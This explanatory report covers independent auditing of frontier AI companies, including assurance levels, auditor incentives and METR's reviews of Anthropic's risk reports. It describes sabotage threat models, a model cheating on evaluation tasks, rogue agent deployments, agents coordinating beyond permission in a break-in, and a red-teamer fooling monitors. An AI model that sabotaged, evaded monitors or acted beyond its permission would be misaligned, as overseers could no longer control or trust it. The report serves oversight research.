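Auditors should therefore look at the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Hardware is useful evidence because nobody can train a large model without it. Suppose a company's chips ran for a total of 100 million hours in three months, and the projects it disclosed to the auditor used 93 million of them. The other 7 million hours might have gone into failed experiments or been recorded badly, or they might have gone into a model missing from the company's list. This check is called compute accounting.

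Decisions matter partly because they help the auditor judge the other evidence. An auditor who knows who wrote a safety report, and what pressure they were under, has a better idea of how far to trust it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The separate levels AL1 to AL3 describe what a tester can access. The costs below are very rough estimates.

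| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion the auditor could support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
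| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to the main systems, safety cases, decision records, samples of logs, interviews across departments | The samples are typical, and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | The company's tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, computing records, internal messages about safety, major decisions as they happen | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
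| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to evade them |

The lower two levels can reveal mistakes and carelessness, while the higher two are meant to reveal deception as well. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call deception the "Volkswagen problem", after the company whose cars recognised the official test. AAL-4 is meant for situations with almost no trust, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

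Brundage and colleagues rate the best work of 2025 at AAL-1, because even testers with special access spent only weeks on each assessment, usually covered one model, and relied heavily on what the company told them. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level, though they acknowledge that such limited work wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields.

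Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. A leader could be, for example, any company that had a system within three months of the best in the world at some point in the past year. At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive. Brundage and colleagues expected this level to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect secrets.

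AAL-3 and AAL-4 are much harder because auditors have to show that nothing important is missing. An employee can turn off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out on a USB stick. Auditors would need to monitor companies constantly and see the information that companies most want to protect.

Cryptography might help with both problems. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but these proofs still take too much computation to be practical at this scale. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. This seems optimistic, since researchers had tried one of the main techniques, tests inside secure enclaves, only on small models. Auditors could do some of the AAL-3 work without new technology by working inside the company with employee-like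 access. American regulators already do this at nuclear plants and the most important banks.

### Following one claim through the levels

If a company claims that its staff never use a new model before a safety review, an auditor would first have to settle what "use" means. For example, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before staff could use it widely, which is a weaker condition than reviewing it before anyone could use it.

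At AAL-1, the auditor reads the review of one model, interviews the people in charge and gets a written statement from the company. The auditor can then report finding no sign that staff used the model early, but only based on dates the company supplied.

At AAL-2, the auditor chooses several models from the company's list, compares the date of each review with the access logs, and asks engineers when they actually began using each model. This could expose a review that somebody wrote up after the model was already in use, but it can miss problems with models outside the sample. If the company skipped the review for two of its 40 models and the auditor checks eight at random, the chance of missing both is (32/40) × (31/39), or about 64%. Checking all 40 would find both if the list is complete.

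At AAL-3, the auditor no longer depends on that list, because the computing records show which models are running. When a new model starts answering staff, an automatic monitor, which the auditor still has to trust, checks for a finished review and raises an alert if there is none.

At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company may be cheating, for example by running a secret model on chips it has reported as idle. Several teams separately check the logs and hardware, and inspect data centres with little warning. Employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power. If none of this reveals cheating, the company's claim is probably true even if it had strong reasons to lie.

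A higher level doesn't make the company's review better. An auditor could confirm at AAL-4 that a company reviews every model, even if each review lasts only ten minutes. To criticise the reviews, the auditor needs a standard for a good review, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that detailed standards of this kind don't yet exist.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Deep access is also of little use if the auditor wants to please the company. Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which tested a different way of hiring and paying auditors of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

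Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

The audits were still unreliable. In the plants that stayed under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but 59% actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, though a proper one cost around 40,000. Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

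The experiment covered 473 plants during the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning.
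- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from hiring better auditors.

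The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

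The researchers made the changes together, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose sharply when the bonuses began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The experiment was also short, and over a longer period the people rechecking the readings might have started colluding with the auditors. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015. The state's pollution regulator had been part of the study team from the start, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

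### What carries over to AI

Gujarat already had certificates, limits on repeat work and penalties for auditors, but audits were still misleading while factories chose and paid their auditors. AI auditing could fail the same way if accreditation is the only reform.

Random rechecks should work for AI audits too. A supervisor could have a second auditor repeat part of an audit with the same access, as Brundage and colleagues also suggest. This would work well for facts, such as whether a review came before staff used a model, but less well for judgements about risk, because two honest experts could disagree. In Gujarat, the original checks and the rechecks measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, so it was fair to pay auditors for accuracy. In an AI audit, a bonus for agreeing with the second auditor could just encourage both to give the conventional answer.

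Random assignment would also be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and each new auditor would have to learn a company's complicated systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to get to know a client. A supervisor could, for example, assign an AI auditor for three years and have another team recheck the work.

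Finally, the factories had reason to act on accurate reports, because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An honest AI audit may change little if nobody can impose a penalty or stop a release.

### Rules for independent auditors

A company can influence its auditor even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, because the auditor hopes to be hired again. Consulting work makes this worse. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to keep the two kinds of work strictly separate and to avoid depending on one client.

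In some other fields, rules treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. That limit would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers, since a firm whose only clients were five developers that paid equal fees would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI.

They also say the money could come from insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy, or businesses that use AI for high-stakes work. They recommend more research before choosing one, but want progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would already require someone other than the audited company to pay.

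Insurers have a reason to want careful audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. They could also offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. But some insurers are trying to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for everyday accidents than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers would therefore have less reason to pay for a careful audit of the worst risks.

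People moving between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. This rule would be a burden in a small field, where many experts also own shares in the companies. As a compromise, the lead auditor could be barred from directly owning shares in the audited company, while its recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under the lead auditor. Someone could abuse this by making the lead auditor a figurehead. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a practice that has improved financial audits.

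An accreditation programme would certify auditors' basic knowledge of AI, auditing and ethics, with extra qualifications in areas such as biosecurity. Academics could train for accreditation and help fill the shortage of auditors. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which seems sensible while experts are scarce.

Auditors may also need legal protection. A company whose share price falls after a critical report could sue a much smaller audit firm, and fear of a lawsuit might keep auditors from examining the riskiest systems. A legal safe harbour would protect auditors who work in good faith and follow agreed practices. Lawmakers would have to write it carefully, because victims would have nobody to sue if neither the developer nor the auditor were liable for a harm.

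### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private firms and nonprofits to do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to match the industry's salaries and speed. A supervisor modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would check the auditors. The United States created the PCAOB under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron's collapse. It is a private nonprofit with public authority that sets standards for financial auditors and inspects their work.

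A similar body for AI would accredit auditors, examine their work, and fine them or take away their accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards. To make it harder for one government or industry to control the body, several governments could appoint board members, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

The PCAOB's record suggests that a supervisor wouldn't be enough. Its inspectors have repeatedly criticised financial auditors for following procedures so mechanically that they risk missing larger problems.

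### Checkbox audits, favourable auditors and expired findings

An exact rule is easy to check, but a company can easily satisfy it without making anything safer, as the ten-minute review shows. A vague rule leaves more room for judgement, but a company can then look for the auditor who interprets it most generously. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals fixed and letting auditors change their methods as AI changes. Auditors should also be free to widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it.

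Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for favourable terms, but a company that chooses its own auditor can still pick a lenient one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public.

Even an excellent audit goes out of date. An auditor might confirm in March that a filter works, and the company might change it in April. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

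Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's decision-making once or twice a year, and look at training runs, releases and serious incidents when they happen. Software would continuously monitor the settings and behaviour of live systems. If a condition behind a finding, such as the model version or its filters, changed significantly, the certificate would automatically drop to a lower level or go back for review.

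Nobody has agreed on what counts as a significant change. If every small update suspended a certificate, customers would soon ignore the suspensions. If only a new model suspended it, an auditor could miss a filter change that made the old model much more dangerous.

### What governments and companies have adopted

Regular audits have made the most progress. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to enact a law requiring frontier developers to hire independent auditors, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The yearly audits start in 2028. They apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The lowest estimate for the cost of an AAL-2 audit is about the same amount, so the fine alone gives such a large company little reason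 to comply.

California has taken steps towards accrediting AI auditors. One new law tasks a state agency with bringing together groups to write standards for auditors, and another creates a register and bans unregistered people from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports. The register would give California some control over who can audit, but a register alone doesn't provide the inspections and repeat checks that a body like the PCAOB would.

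OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX made voluntary commitments under a White House accord in September 2026. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but set no date for the auditors to finish. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance.

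In November, Desai (2026) criticised the accord in *Schellman CEO* and asked who would audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is a good question. Under both the accord and the Illinois law, developers hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

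## What have the deepest outside reviews found?

METR has gradually moved from testing models to checking what companies conclude about them. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's written arguments about risk, a report on the internal models of four companies, and an eleven-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

METR relied partly on confidential evidence for all of this work, so readers have to take a lot on trust. It therefore matters what the companies could remove or block:

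| Publication | What a company could do beforehand | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Check the text for confidential information | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Remove sensitive information, or block the whole review | METR made one minor point vaguer |
| Review on automated research, May 2026 | Remove sensitive information, or block the whole review | Anthropic removed nothing |
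| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, covering February and March 2026 | Remove or anonymise its own information, or leave silently | Some supporting details disappeared |
| Review on misalignment, October 2026 | Remove any part, or block the whole review | Anthropic removed nothing |
| Assessment of AI-driven research, November 2026 | Remove any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

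### The 2025 pilot

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. By sabotage they meant actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the next model's training data. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties it might later have under its own policy, and published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

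Anthropic's argument rested on three claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that required working alone for more than tens of minutes. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. Anthropic then examined nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe and argued that each added little risk.

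For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal criticism and samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on. For example, it asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had trained the model to silently hide an ability, that the model had never deliberately underperformed in tests, and that METR could see the model's actual reasoning and not a summary.

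Anthropic initially said in one of its answers that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out while still acting on them.

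This was probably the review's most useful result. Testers could have run the model for months without learning how Anthropic had trained it, but a specific question led the company to check its own records.

METR did much less to check whether Anthropic was telling the truth. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers and compare their accounts. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models.

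METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning about them. METR thought this unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

Anthropic had also asked METR to judge the redactions in the public version of its own report. The redacted material included how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ across generations. METR had both versions, so it could confirm that the redactions were reasonable and say which ones affected its conclusions. Readers can't do this themselves because they can't tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a trade secret or a bad result.

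### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

METR began reviewing the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, six days after Anthropic released the model. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two main disagreements with the report's argument.

One of METR's doubts was about the alignment tests. METR thought the model could probably tell that many of the scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected its behaviour. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its time-horizon tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked both models in the same way. The tests might therefore have missed worse cases too, so METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model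 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from them.

The other disagreement was about how capable the model was. Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit was a survey of 16 employees, and METR doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed its assessment. Anthropic had used an automated scan to find training tasks that rewarded power-seeking. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could secretly carry out harmful side tasks, and said the model was probably worse at this than it had reported. This made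 METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried about unnoticed mistakes in other experiments.

METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the January break-in by an early version of the model. Anthropic had not yet discovered the break-in when METR wrote this. METR's statement was still accurate because the break-in wasn't part of public use, but the case shows that a lack of known incidents is reassuring only if someone has searched for them properly.

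METR examined the survey more closely in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). In the February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy to support this claim, so it relied mainly on the 16 employees' answers. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

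METR obtained the questionnaire and found several problems:

- The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. If all 16 employees had privately thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have got a unanimous "unlikely".
- The survey's introduction said that Anthropic would use the answers to rule the danger in or out, and the heading above the crucial question mentioned abilities "we don't expect to see". Both could have encouraged people to give low estimates.
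- Five employees first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but didn't do the same with those who had given reassuring answers. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.
- METR's earlier experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

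One of the five participants never directly answered whether the model met the threshold, yet Anthropic reported that no participant thought it did. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. Anthropic was expected to correct this, so METR published one review of the original text and another that anticipated the changes.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had tried to show that the model couldn't fully automate research, but progress could become dangerously fast even without full automation. This could happen if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

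METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate, and on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own evaluations, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of science.

A reviewer can reasonably accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. But much of the other evidence for this conclusion existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. Before the release, a reviewer would have had to ask for much more information or withhold agreement.

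### The Frontier Risk Report

Reviews of one company's arguments can't show whether the whole industry has a problem. METR planned to assess companies instead of individual models and combine the results into regular public reports on the risk of losing control of AI (METR, 2025).

METR tried this for the first time between 16 February and 16 March 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with the company which private facts METR could disclose, and then wrote the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

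METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Like a detective, it considered three things:

| Question | What METR considered | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means | The harmful actions agents are able to take | Can an agent launch copies of itself on company computers and keep them running? |
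| Motive | Whether agents might try | Do agents ignore restrictions when these get in the way of a task? |
| Opportunity | Whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards | Would monitoring or security staff notice the copies? |

An agent needs all three, so a very capable model with no inclination to misbehave is safe in this respect, as is a badly behaved model that can't do much. This lets METR combine kinds of evidence that are hard to compare directly, such as test scores, records of misbehaviour and information about security.

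METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents couldn't have made these deployments highly robust, so a company that investigated seriously could probably have shut them down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so this wasn't a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but they coordinated for weeks in ways the company hadn't permitted. The incident makes METR's judgement about small deployments look reasonable.

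Some of the evidence about opportunity came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. Playing a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled some monitors with modest effort, according to METR (2026). But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore thought that the models of the time would find it very hard to fool the monitors, because they did much of their planning in text that monitors could read. That conclusion would no longer hold if models learned to plan without writing. METR's *Updates* reports that two researchers from METR and Redwood Research did a similar exercise at OpenAI in October and also found new weaknesses.

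The four companies had no right to approve the public report, though they saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. This was an improvement on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that June, which needed OpenAI's approval.

However, any company could have withdrawn from the project before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. Readers therefore can't know whether another company took part and withdrew. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to withdraw, so a report based on the companies that stayed could make the industry look safer than it is.

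METR was unusually open about other compromises. It noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It said it relies on good relationships with the companies and that this had influenced its decisions.

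Letting companies leave without public notice may have been a reasonable concession to get four competitors into a first trial. It would be much harder to justify in a regular assessment, because the public would need to know when a company stopped taking part.

### Low risk because of limited ability

In October 2026, METR again reviewed Anthropic's argument about misaligned models, this time as presented in the August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as relatively lightweight. They read Anthropic's internal version of the report but used no other evidence.

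The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

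A model's limited ability is a good reason to think it is safe, but that reason stops applying once models improve enough. Good safeguards and reliable alignment could in principle protect people from more capable models too. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion about its July models but gives little reason to expect the same conclusion about their successors.

### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

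How long that reassurance lasts depends on how fast the models are improving. METR published its assessment of this on 5 November, 16 days after the October review.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. The benchmark data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

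METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

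METR's overall estimate of about twice the earlier rate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as a good result. AP (2026) left out this qualification and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That goes further than the evidence, because real research also includes messy problems without good benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very uncertain about this. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, AI would account for about 8 of the 10 extra points. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

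The exact figure matters because Anthropic watches for a sustained doubling of its pace that it can attribute to AI. If AI alone had raised the yearly gain from 10 points to 18, the increase would be slightly less than a doubling, but the uncertainty is much larger than that 2-point shortfall.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written about this in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

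This disagreement came partly from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

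The public wording was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it hid how close the company thought it was to the threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic let METR freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the best evidence for them. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help its rivals do the same, which would increase the risk METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

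METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted information and to say whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, METR was able to tell readers that almost none of the missing passages affected its assessment.

Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case for acceleration than the published benchmarks did. That may be true, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The redactions included analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't judge one of the most important findings, that METR saw no bottlenecks.

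Readers can still learn something from a conclusion without seeing the evidence, if they have reason to trust whoever reached it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have set out to prove it. But the more evidence a company removes, the more a review's value depends on the reviewer's independence.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement even if its rivals didn't follow.

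On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this kind of access to six people from METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work. It cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

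The change could fix some weaknesses in the earlier reviews. In 2025, METR had to wait for volunteers to interview, and in May 2026 it received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. Evaluators who can look up records themselves depend less on what the company chooses to send. They can also notice a problem when it arises, instead of months later in a risk report.

But outside reviewers with the same access as the risk team may have the same blind spots. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons failed to run on its contractor platforms for almost a year, so the risk team's tools would not necessarily have helped an outsider find the problem. Even without a veto, Anthropic could redact most of the evidence in an analysis, as it did in November, unless the new terms limit redactions.

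### Is METR independent enough?

A month before Anthropic announced these terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

The first criticism relies on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would usually have to withdraw from auditing it.

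METR has stricter rules about money. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts free tokens from AI companies but not their money, and it turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust METR, but staff may still find it hard to criticise their friends.

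METR's record is mixed evidence of its independence. It called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate in May, did much the same in October, and publicly disagreed with the company about a threshold in November. A captured reviewer would probably not have done that. Yet METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about catastrophic risk in all five reviews. Those conclusions may all have been right, and METR gave sensible reasons for agreeing. But nobody knows what it would do if it thought a popular model was too dangerous to keep in use.

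The criticism about staffing is easier to check. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, and putting six people in each of the four companies that took part in the Frontier Risk Report would take 24. METR could hire more, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But finding or training people with the right experience takes time, and hiring them from AI companies would add to the social ties.

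METR also has to protect what it learns. In August, it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators could reduce this risk by working on Anthropic's hardware, because less confidential material would leave the company.

Gyges's criticism about authority is the strongest, and the October terms don't address it. Six people with good access can discover more than a visitor, and Anthropic can't veto their analysis. But a bank can't remove its supervisor for writing a critical report, and the supervisor can order the bank to change. METR has no such power over Anthropic, which granted the access voluntarily.

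### Is this an audit?

Before any of these reviews, METR publicly corrected people who thought of it as an auditor. It said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability.

METR's work has since come closer to auditing, which requires non-public information and stated criteria. METR had non-public information for all five reviews of Anthropic's arguments. In the first three, it went through the main claims one by one and graded the information, the reasoning and how far it agreed. Brundage and colleagues count this kind of review as an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

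METR mostly used its own criteria, however, because there is no agreed standard for an adequate argument about AI risk. It also spent much more time on Anthropic's reasoning than on the company's practices. In May, for example, it examined the survey questions in detail but couldn't read the follow-up conversations. The November review of automated research comes closest to an audit, because METR compared Anthropic's claim with the company's own threshold and had extensive private data for the comparison.

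These reviews can fairly be called limited audits of some of Anthropic's claims, not of the whole company. The Frontier Risk Report was a risk assessment rather than an audit, because METR didn't measure the four companies against a standard. The embedded evaluators could go further if Anthropic's terms let them choose what to examine. For example, they could pick several internal models and check whether each one's safety review came before staff began using it.

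## What do government testers do, and can a government hold back a release?

A government can order Anthropic to change a product or delay a release if it has a legal power that applies, but METR can't, however much access it has. Governments also test models themselves, and their testers may know things that private groups don't.

Some dangers are hard to judge without secret information. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it admitted knowing little about the state weapons programmes that one of its thresholds concerned. Government testers with security clearances can compare a model's answers with what such programmes have done, or with cyberattacks that intelligence agencies have never made public. They can also run tests on classified computer systems, which makes leaks less likely.

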